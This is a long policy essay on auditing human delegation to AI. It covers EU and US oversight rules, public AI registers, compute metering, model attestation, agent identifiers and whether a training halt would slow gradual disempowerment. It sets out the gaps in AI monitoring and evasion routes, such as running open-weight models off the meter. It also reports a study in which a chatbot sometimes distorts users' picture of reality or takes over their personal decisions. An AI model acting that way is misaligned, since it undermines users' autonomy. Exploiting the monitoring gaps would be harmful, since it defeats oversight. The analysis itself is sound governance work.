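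The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also says that the people overseeing a system should remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding claims for public benefits.

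Lawmakers have postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Nobody can therefore say yet how well companies comply. Once the duties apply, national authorities will have to choose between cheap checklists and more expensive tests with planted errors.

The Act also gives companies some room to classify their own systems. A system in a listed field can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because it only prepares files for a person to assess. Systems that profile individuals always count as high-risk. For other systems, regulators may have to argue with companies about how much a system influences decisions, the same kind of question that New York left to employers.

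### Registers of government AI

Governments should find it easier to monitor their own offices than private firms, since they can order their offices to answer questions. A register also requires little of an agency, which has to say what AI it uses and for what purpose but does not have to prove who makes each decision.

A 2020 order and a 2022 law have required US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined the inventory of the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In June 2025 the IRS listed 126 uses, of which 65 were exempt from publication because they were sensitive or were certain kinds of research. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the agency would benefit.

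GAO's auditors read documents and interviewed officials, and found that the IRS's AI inventory omitted several tools the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The IRS listed other uses late. It had begun work on a system for spotting disloyal insiders in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. Its first public list, in August 2022, had ten entries, although the agency had already started at least 43 other projects that it would later add to its internal inventory. The first list may therefore have included fewer than one in five of the projects the IRS had started by then.

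Some of those 43 were probably exempt or outside the definition then in use. Officials told GAO that the definition kept changing. For instance, the government's 2023 guidance counted every regression model, a standard statistical method, as AI, but the 2024 guidance did not. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include checking the quality of entries and telling staff more clearly what to report.

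Other agencies have had similar problems. GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The Small Business Administration had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since 2021, but it didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before. It is hard to tell how much of that increase is new AI and how much is better reporting.

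Britain's register also started slowly. In March 2024 it contained seven records, Computer Weekly reports, and only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard behind it. Government departments must now publish records, as must other public bodies that deal directly with the public. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact with people, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

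By July 2025 the register had more than 70 records. An article published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a later total of 125 and says the government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, every relevant tool that departments had identified. This improvement came after ministers made publication compulsory and set a deadline. But the target did not cover tools that departments had failed to identify. In February 2026 another minister still described the register as being in a phased rollout, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

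Under a government policy, Australian agencies post statements about their AI use on their own websites. The agency in charge of the policy considered 92 agencies bound by it and compliant. Researchers who searched for the statements identified another 30 public bodies that the policy might cover, but found no statements from them. As in New York, they could not tell whether these bodies had broken the rule or were exempt from it. New York City's own government has a similar weakness because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

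GAO's work suggests that an auditor with access to contracts and staff can find much of what a register omits, so the gaps come mainly from weak enforcement and shifting definitions. Even a complete register would reveal little about delegation. For example, an entry for a system that helps choose whom to audit does not show whether officials follow its suggestions half the time or always.

### Which failures would remain under a better law

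| Rule | What went wrong | Main cause | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers decided for themselves whether they were covered | Vague wording | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
| Local Law 144 | The city found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 | Weak enforcement | Trained reviewers and inspections without a complaint |
| Local Law 144, Colorado, Connecticut | Nobody can see how much the software influenced one person's judgement | Unobservable fact | Cut-off comparisons, planted errors or blind decisions, each in some cases |
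| Article 22 | A signature can make an automated decision look human | Unobservable fact | Look at outcomes, as the court did |
| US inventories | Agencies left tools out or listed them years late | Weak enforcement and changing definitions | Compare the list with contracts and interview staff |
| UK register | Seven records in March 2024 | Weak enforcement | A compulsory duty with a deadline |

Better drafting or more effort would reduce most of the recorded failures, which weakens the claim that these laws prove delegation impossible to audit. New York's law has hardly had a fair test, because the city made little effort to enforce it for two years.

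But wording is sometimes vague because the law regulates something inspectors cannot see. Legislators write "substantially assist" or "materially influence" because they want to regulate how far people rely on software, and there is no sharper term for a degree of reliance. They could make the law clearer by covering every employer that has the software, which an inspector could check from invoices. But the law would then burden employers whose recruiters make their own judgments as much as those whose recruiters approve everything the software recommends.

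### How other dispersed activities became checkable

No government could watch the millions of people who earn wages, drive lorries or keep company accounts. Governments made these activities checkable by requiring records or by getting information from someone other than the person being inspected.

Tax provides the clearest figures. An American employer deducts income tax from wages and reports the wages to the IRS, which compares the report with the worker's tax return. Other income reaches people with less of a trail. The IRS's estimates for the tax years 2014 to 2016 show how much this matters:

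| Information the IRS receives from others | Typical income | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
| Partial reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Small-business profits, rent | 55% |

Taxpayers fail to report about $10 of every $1,000 in wages, compared with $550 of every $1,000 in income that nobody else reports. This is partly because a shopkeeper's profit is harder to calculate than a salary, but the difference is so large that outside reports must account for much of it. The difference also shows what happens when a government relies on honest self-reporting, as New York does with hiring software.

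A tachograph records when a lorry moves, how far and how fast. EU rules generally limit drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day, with ten allowed twice a week, and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Police can read the record at the roadside, and inspectors can examine many weeks of records at the company's office. A driver who cannot produce the required records commits an offence even if nobody can prove that they drove too long. Some drivers cheat, for instance by putting a magnet near the sensor so that the lorry appears to be standing still. Approved workshops therefore seal and recheck the devices, and newer models detect many such tricks. British unions fought the tachograph in the 1970s, calling it the "spy in the cab", and Britain made it compulsory only after the European court ruled against the government in 1979.

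Financial auditors cannot watch every sale, so they take samples of a company's transactions, trace them to invoices and deliveries, and ask banks to confirm how much money the company has. The method works if the confirmation comes from someone independent. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Philippine bank accounts turned out not to exist, although its auditor had approved its financial statements for years.

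### What an equivalent for AI decisions would need

The first requirement would be an automatic record of each case. The software would log the time, the model's version and recommendation, and the final decision, in a form the office could not alter later. As with a tachograph, a missing log would itself have to be an offence, because otherwise an office could hide violations by keeping no records.

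A customer service rule that New York City proposed in October 2026 would require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with an automated system and to offer a way to reach a person. WilmerHale reports that companies would also have to keep logs of every covered interaction for three years. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December as the deadline for comments, so the rule is not yet final. Inspectors could check compliance unusually easily, because anyone can call a company and ask for a person.

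A log that the office keeps about itself is still self-reported, so inspectors would need a second record to compare it with, and the obvious source is the company that supplies the AI. Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 claims a year and reports using AI for 20,000 of them. If the supplier's records show recommendations on 48,000 separate claims, the office has failed to report at least 28,000. The supplier would be reluctant to expose a customer, but if it charged per case, it could not hide the use without also falsifying its sales records. The check would be weaker if the supplier charged a flat subscription, and it would fail if the office ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

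The people affected by decisions could supply another record. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to a $131.5 million settlement with New York over its treatment of delivery workers. According to WilmerHale, the company must also set up a system for workers to send trip details directly to DCWP, which can use them to identify violations. Job applicants and benefit claimants could similarly submit their rejection letters, with a case number that inspectors could match to the logs. The applicants and claimants would know that they had been rejected, but not whether a person made the decision.

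With such records, inspectors could verify some limits on delegation quite well. A spending cap is still the best candidate, since banks could report payments by AI systems much as employers report wages. Where the supplier keeps independent records, inspectors could also check whether an office stays under a ceiling on the share of cases in which it uses AI.

Nominal human approval would remain difficult to detect, because no instrument measures whether a caseworker has thought about a claim. Lorry driving is easier to check because a tachograph measures the vehicle's movement, which is very close to what the law restricts.

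Lawmakers could respond by reversing the burden of proof, so that every decision counts as the AI's unless a person recorded their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. An office that wanted credit for human decisions would have to produce the evidence, and an inspector would only need to check the order of two entries in a log. Staff in a hurry could still enter careless first answers, but an inspector could tell from the office's records if those answers were little better than guesses and staff nearly always switched to the software's view.

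## What monitoring chips can reveal about use

There are far too many offices for inspectors to check delegation in each one. But most offices use AI by sending requests to large data centres, which use the same kinds of chips that inspectors would count to verify a halt on training. A government could therefore try to supervise the use of AI from the data centres.

Suppose two ministries each receive 50,000 applications for building permits a year. Both send every application to the same commercial AI model, with the same instruction to check it against the rules and recommend approval or refusal. Each request contains about 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and each reply contains 1,000. In the first ministry, an official reads the reply alongside the application before deciding. In the second, a simple program finds the word "approve" or "refuse" in the reply and sends out the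 permit or the rejection letter. Only the second ministry has delegated its decisions, but the data centre does the same work for both.

### What AI companies could disclose

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants AI companies to report regularly how they use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests categories such as AI research, safety research and inference for outside customers. Third-party auditors would confirm that the chips they can monitor are used as the company reports, and that the company isn't secretly using others. The proposal is meant to slow AI development, for example by letting a company prove that it uses no more than 10% of its compute for AI research.

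Such reports look feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, and outsiders already make rough estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had between 1.3 and 2.2 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, and that it divided its compute that year about evenly between research and inference.

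Both ministries' requests would count as inference for outside customers, along with students' essays and holiday plans. Growth in that category would show that customers were using more AI, but not what for. The disclosures would reveal more about delegation inside the AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Audited figures like these would give early warning that a laboratory was handing its own research to AI, but they wouldn't show whether its researchers still checked the results.

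A government that wants to know how AI is being used would also need reports from cloud companies. The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Smaller developers and people running open-weight models probably account for part of the rest.

### Metering and customer checks

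AI companies already meter inference because they charge for it by the token. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools for governing AI after training and finds that 15, including metering, have some commercial version in use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record the number of input and output tokens for each request, so a regulator could ask them for each customer's total. Each ministry's total would be 400 million tokens in and 50 million out.

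The companies also limit how fast customers can send requests. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026. At that rate, the second ministry could still decide a year's permits in under ten days. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit the ministry to less than one application every ten minutes, day and night, which would make the model too slow for most other work.

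Customer checks would show who is behind each account. Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some researchers want cloud providers to do the same. Providers can already link requests to an account, but their identity checks are usually less thorough than a bank's. When a ministry buys permit software from a contractor, the provider may know only the contractor, so a regulator would have to make contractors name their own customers. The regulator would also need rules on keeping records, since OpenAI deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of data retention entirely.

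Usage figures are much more informative when an inspector compares them with staff numbers. Suppose the first ministry has 40 permit officials and the second has two, each working 1,600 hours a year. The first ministry then has about 77 minutes of staff time for each application, and the second has less than four. Reading 6,000 words takes around 25 minutes, so the inspector can conclude that most applications to the second ministry aren't read by its officials. Officials in the first ministry have time to read theirs, but the inspector can't tell from these figures whether they do.

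### Proving which model ran

A government might allow ministries to use only models that have passed certain tests. Inference-only chips could enforce this rule in hardware if manufacturers locked them to approved models. With ordinary chips, inspectors would need proof of which model produced an answer.

One source of proof is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that signs a statement of the code it has run. Ansari expects AI companies could offer this to customers in two or three years, since cloud providers already sell the underlying technology. A certificate attached to every answer would take about five to ten years.

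Inspectors could also re-run requests, as they would re-run declared training jobs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that they could require an exact match, because common inference software can give exactly repeatable results if the inspector has enough information about how the original job ran. The rounding errors in the results depend on the hardware and software that produced them, so an inspector could use them to detect altered software or hidden work running alongside the declared requests. The inspector wouldn't need identical chips, since Cankaya reproduced the behaviour of several Nvidia chip models in software.

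*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, describes how rival states might check both AI models and their uses. Devices on a data centre's network cables would take digital fingerprints of everything that passed through, while the operator kept the original data. Inspectors would later pick random samples for an isolated computer to examine, and it would disclose only the facts both sides had agreed to share. The draft argues that total compute, or the share used for inference, reveals too little to enforce detailed rules. It says the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose.

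Some prohibited uses are easier to detect than others. If someone asks a model to write a fraudulent email, the text of the request may reveal the fraud. But if two ministries send the same text and receive the same reply, and the second then breaks a rule against automated permits, the violation happens after the reply has left the data centre. Even an inspector who could read every request would find no difference between the two ministries.

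### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as placing an order or changing a database, as well as answer questions. An agent's identifier, like a car's number plate, can be traced to the company or person responsible. The agent presents it to the bank or database it is dealing with.

Identifiers come closest to revealing delegation because they are attached to actions. If the second ministry replaced its program with an agent that issued permits directly, the permit database would record that the agent had issued all 50,000. Some of the technology exists. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their agents' records so that their own systems can detect tampering. Ansari notes, however, that outsiders cannot yet verify where such a record came from.

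The ministry could avoid leaving this evidence by keeping its old program, or by paying a clerk to copy the model's answers into the database under the clerk's own name. Identifiers can therefore prove that an AI system acted, but a missing identifier does not prove that a person made the decision. Identifiers would work better for payments, because a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that had none. That would make a cap on unsupervised AI spending easier to enforce.

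| Tool | What it can establish | Would it distinguish the two ministries? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute disclosures | How much compute goes to research and how much to customers | No |
| Metering | How much each account uses | Only alongside staff numbers, if officials had too little time to read |
| Customer checks | Who is behind an account | No |
| Proof of the model | Which model produced an answer | No |
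| Agent identifiers | Which agent took an action, and for whom | Only if the agent issues the permits itself |

None of these tools can establish whether an official was free to refuse the model's advice. Suppose a new manager in the first ministry demands a written explanation whenever an official disagrees with the model, but not when they agree. A year later, officials rarely disagree. The ministry has gradually delegated its decisions to the model, but it still sends the same number of requests to the same model from the same account.

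An inspector would have to visit the ministry to discover this, and either interview officials or plant errors in the model's advice. Chip data could still make those visits more productive. Metering with customer checks would give auditors most of the list of AI-using offices they need for sampling, and they could start with the offices that send the most requests per official.

### Why monitoring use is more invasive

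Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to prevent training, and they concede that controlling inference would need more invasive measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats restricting training, inference and post-training (further training of an existing model) as separate capacities, so a government that has one may lack the others. The paper warns that regulating dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive than regulating it beforehand, and might be impossible.

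These opinions are not independent, because three researchers who favour a halt worked on both documents. They were thinking of catastrophically dangerous models, but their reasoning also applies to ordinary uses such as building permits. An inspector can establish the size of a training run without reading anybody's messages, but has to examine what people send a model to find out what they use it for. In the ministries' case, that includes applicants' names, addresses and plans. Ansari likewise finds that monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring training runs does not.

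Checks on use are also weak against governments. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 tools inadequate against a state that runs its own AI systems, and the other three only partly effective. Metering works because AI companies have commercial reasons to count customers' tokens accurately, but a government that owns the data centre has no such reason and could falsify the count.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids some of these problems by covering only uses that involve thousands of chips over several months. At that scale, inspectors could eventually identify which models, data and code ran, without intruding on smaller activities. But the second ministry's permits need far less computing than that, so a treaty like this would deliberately exclude them.

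### Models that run outside the data centre

An office can avoid the meter by running an open-weight model on its own computers, because no supplier then counts its tokens or checks its identity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, describes Kimi K2.6 as the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its compressed weights take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven could hold the model, and the treaty lets anyone keep 16 outside monitored sites. At a combined 1,000 tokens a second, which is a low assumption, those 16 chips could write all of the second ministry's replies for the year in 14 hours.

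The ministry would give up little quality by doing so. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October, but checking a building application against the rules probably doesn't require the latest model.

Governments have few good ways to close this gap in monitoring. They could restrict the release of new open-weight models, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers technically easy, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The paper rates two other options as far from ready: models that run only on particular hardware, and monitoring of consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

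Large offices could not hide local use completely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a ministry's auditors should notice a purchase of that size. They would then have to examine the server and the people using it, so inspectors would be back in the office instead of the data centre. If metering led to taxes or limits, more offices would have a reason to buy such servers.

### Whether a cap on total inference would work

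Governments could also limit the total amount of inference without distinguishing good uses from bad ones. They might restrict the number of chips that serve customers, or give each AI company a yearly quota. Inspectors could count chips and hours without reading any requests, so a cap would be much less invasive than a ban on particular uses.

A limit on delegation to AI would have to restrain very fast growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the estimate covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 and has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Agents need to keep a lot of earlier text in memory. Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which are especially good at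 this, supplied about 73% of agentic capacity but only half of raw computing power.

These figures measure what the hardware could do in theory, but in a test with one model, a leading chip achieved about half of its calculated output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips should bring about a 2.2-fold gain per chip, compared with eightfold for the last big step.

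The difference between the two growth rates makes it hard to write a cap. The same amount of raw computing supported almost 80% more agentic work in 2026 than in 2025, so a cap in FLOP would have let the use of agents keep growing. A cap on tokens would avoid this, but companies could get more work out of each token. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that a fixed level of AI performance becomes 13 times cheaper each year. Some of that comes from cheaper hardware, but governments would probably still have to tighten any cap every year to keep the amount of useful work constant.

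A bigger objection is that important decisions need very little inference. Suppose AI made ten billion official and business decisions a year, more than one for every person alive, and wrote 1,000 tokens for each. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending mainly on the length of the documents the model had to read. Even at the lowest rate, those chips could make all ten billion decisions in under six hours. If the models reasoned for 100 times as long about each decision, the work would take 23 days. A cap that cut this capacity by 90% would still leave enough to make all the decisions each year.

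Higher prices would not deter the second ministry either. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. At the higher price, a 1,000-token reply costs three cents, plus a charge for reading the application. If a cap made inference 100 times more expensive, the reply would cost $3, which is still less than paying an official to study the application for half an hour.

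The effect on jobs where AI agents work all day would be very different. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. If the price rose tenfold, the same work would cost $3,000 a day, and the company might prefer to hire more engineers. A cap could slow the replacement of human labour and the loss of wages that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It would be a crude but workable policy for governments mainly worried about jobs.

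Much of the harm from a cap would fall on ordinary users. Epoch AI expects a shortage even without one, because demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold. It predicts that the largest models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones. A cap would make the shortage worse. A student might lose an AI tutor, and a small clinic might lose its help with diagnosis, while banks and ministries could easily afford to keep automating their decisions. Governments could reserve part of the quota for schools and hospitals, but then officials would have to judge which uses deserved it, and inspectors would have to check that the recipients used it as promised.

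## Whether halting training would slow delegation

A halt on training would reduce gradual disempowerment only if people then delegated fewer decisions to AI than they would have without it. AI's share of decisions depends on how many it can handle and how many of those decisions people delegate to it. A halt limits what AI can handle, but its effect on how much of that work people delegate is uncertain, and some proposals for a pause would probably speed up delegation.

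### What a halt could preserve

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because employers and governments need them. A firm that could replace its accountants with AI can bargain harder over their pay, even if it hasn't replaced anyone. People's influence therefore depends partly on what AI could do, and halting training would stop much of the growth in its abilities.

A halt on training could protect many people if AI can do part of most jobs but all of very few. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks. Employers could dismiss half their staff if those tasks made up the whole of half the jobs, but they would still need somebody in each post if the tasks were spread evenly across every job. In a March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic cites the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, whose work suggests that in some kinds of job, employment might fall only once AI can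 do all the tasks. If a halt left AI unable to do one essential task in each of those jobs, employers could still need many of the people who do them.

A halt would also give institutions time to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is mainly about existential risk, but it also mentions job loss and social disruption as reasons to slow down. Courts and parliaments work more slowly than AI companies. The SCHUFA ruling took more than five years, and at the recent pace of AI development, a bank could replace its scoring software several times in that period, each time with a more capable model.

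People could use the time a halt gives them to get AI working on their own behalf. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes that everyone should have an AI representative, which would look after their interests and warn them if, for example, voters were about to lose control of a democracy. The post concedes that good representatives may arrive only after much of the disempowerment has happened. One reply argues that until AI is good enough to make its user's skill irrelevant, corporations and governments will get more out of it than ordinary people will. Another asks what one person's representative could do against a government running tens of thousands of copies of a better model. A halt would prevent the better model from being built, but the government could still run more copies of existing models.

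### How far use lags behind ability

A halt would leave existing models in place, and companies are far from using everything those models can do. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI in the previous two weeks, sending each round to 200,000 of the 1.2 million firms in its sample. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) plots the results up to 22 October. Averaged over six rounds, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in some part of the business, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. The figure for the largest firms was about 13% in September 2025, but the Bureau has since broadened the question, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

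Other surveys find that more firms use AI, but not very intensively. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

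Small firms show a similar gap between trying AI and depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August survey of 2,473 people who had completed a Goldman Sachs business programme. Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into core operations. People who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most owners. The share of AI users who used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, which brings AI closer to important decisions. But none of these surveys established who makes those decisions.

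An Anthropic labour-market study tried to measure the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. It started from a list of the tasks in about 800 American occupations. In 2023, other researchers had judged which of these tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software. Anthropic then checked which ones people were doing with Claude at work, counting automated use fully and assisted use at half weight. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could theoretically speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. About 30% of all workers had jobs, such as cooking or bartending, in which Claude did almost nothing.

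Dividing 33% by 94% suggests that people in computing jobs use about a third of what AI offers, but the figure is rough. It counts only Claude, so it understates total use. The ratings of what AI can do predate today's models. But a model that makes a task twice as fast may still need a person to make the decisions, so the 94% overstates how much work people could delegate.

### Whether people delegate or use AI as an assistant

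Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little input, for example by asking for a translation. It counts a conversation as assisted if the user learns something, develops a draft with Claude or asks for feedback.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the shift towards delegation has not been steady. In September 2025, its *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated complete tasks had jumped from 27% to 39%. But in January 2026, Anthropic reported that assisted use had grown to just over half of conversations on its consumer website. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the share of assisted use as 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026.

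The February figure comes from a report in which Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its website and its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Automation fell sharply on the API, a drop that PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Some uses with little human involvement still grew quickly, with sales outreach and automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubling their share of traffic in three months.

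Those figures may miss a shift from chatbots to agents. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, in which the model can work alone for long periods. The typical user went through 13 rounds of conversation to get a blog post from the chat products, but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Part of the gap remained when both ran on the same model.

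This comparison weakens the case for a halt because it suggests that companies can increase delegation without a new training run, by putting an existing model into different software. But the people who choose Claude Code may also be those most willing to delegate, and practice does not always lead to delegation. In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through drafts with it and less likely to hand over whole tasks. Their conversations were also more successful.

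### What happens at companies that use AI heavily

Anthropic shows how far a company can take delegation with existing models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study assumes a 40-hour week for people and adds up the running time of all agents, including those working in parallel. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents do six times as much useful work.

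A halt on training would not remove the pressure to delegate, because the bottleneck in using AI agents is now human attention. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. If a company can run more agents than its staff can supervise, it can raise output by supervising each one less, even if the models never improve.

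Most companies are nowhere near that point, partly because reorganising is difficult. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews by the company's economists with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often required the business to reorganise jobs around AI. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a company that tried to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating approvals. The reviewers objected, and managers considered offering gift cards to win them over.

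How much a halt would slow delegation depends on why offices use AI for less than it can do. If they hold back mainly because current models make too many mistakes, a halt would preserve that reason. If they hold back because of old software, legal uncertainty or reluctant staff, they could overcome those obstacles during a halt and continue delegating for years. Anthropic mentions both kinds of reason, but its data are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

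### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Some people may already be losing control over their own lives by relying on AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from no risk to severe risk. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of people's judgements.

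The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions that depend on the user's values. Among severe risks, distorting reality was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, apparently sent them, and immediately returned for the next one.

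Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.018% of conversations contained evidence that someone had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 containing such evidence.

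These rates don't measure delegation. Sharma and colleagues would not call someone disempowered for relying on satellite navigation instead of the stars, because losing that skill doesn't stop them from acting on their values. They also studied private conversations, so their results offer little evidence about ministries or banks. The results do suggest that human influence could decline before AI replaces anyone, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that no longer reflects the people's values.

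In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. If new models caused the increase, a halt might have prevented it, but users may also have come to trust AI more, or different users may have started giving feedback. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so companies would have a commercial reason to keep allowing them during a halt.

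### A rough calculation

A simple model shows how ability and handover combine:

delegated share = share of decisions AI can handle × share of those that people hand over

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI can handle 50% of decisions today and people delegate 20% of those, so AI makes 10% of all decisions. Without a halt, AI can eventually handle 90% of decisions and people delegate 80% of those, so AI makes 72% of all decisions. With a halt, AI can still handle only 50%, but people keep adopting it until they delegate 80% of those, so AI makes 40% of all decisions.

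The halt prevents 32 of the 62 percentage points of growth, or about half. Delegation still quadruples, because existing models can already handle many more decisions than people delegate to them. A limit that kept the handover at 20% while AI became able to handle 90% of decisions would hold the delegated share at 18%, preventing 54 points of growth. Even an imperfectly enforced limit that let the handover rise to 44% would prevent as much growth as the halt.

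The model treats all decisions alike, which probably understates the value of a halt. Today's AI systems may be able to handle building permits and small loans, while more capable ones could decide which industries a country supports or how it fights a war. If so, the 32 points that a halt prevents would include many of the decisions that matter most. The model also assumes that people hand over the same proportion with or without a halt, although more capable AI systems might persuade them to hand over more.

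### Pauses that make AI cheaper to use

The AI Futures Project suggests several ways for the US government to slow AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Auditors with extensive access would check that the chips were serving customers, and companies would have to agree not to train on the resulting data. Any chips that customers didn't need would sit idle.

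The AI Futures Project prefers this design as a first step because it is relatively simple to enforce and needs almost no preparation. Companies could not train frontier models but would keep earning money from existing ones. The group sees it as a stopgap until the government can allow some training again, for instance by reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. It admits that companies might generate training data before the pause to use afterwards, and that people would keep finding ways to make inference more efficient.

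A halt on training could make delegation much cheaper. A company that had divided its compute evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI apparently did in 2025, would have about twice as much inference compute to sell once the halt began. Idle chips would earn nothing, so the company would gain from cutting prices to just above the cost of running them. It could no longer win customers with a better model, so it would probably put more effort into helping them use the current one. Lower prices would matter mainly for jobs in which AI agents work all day, because brief decisions are already cheap.

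Extra compute can also widen the range of work an existing model can do. Ansari points out that developers can let the model reason for longer, attempt a problem many times, or work through a chain of tools. Companies with twice as much inference to sell could offer more of these options.

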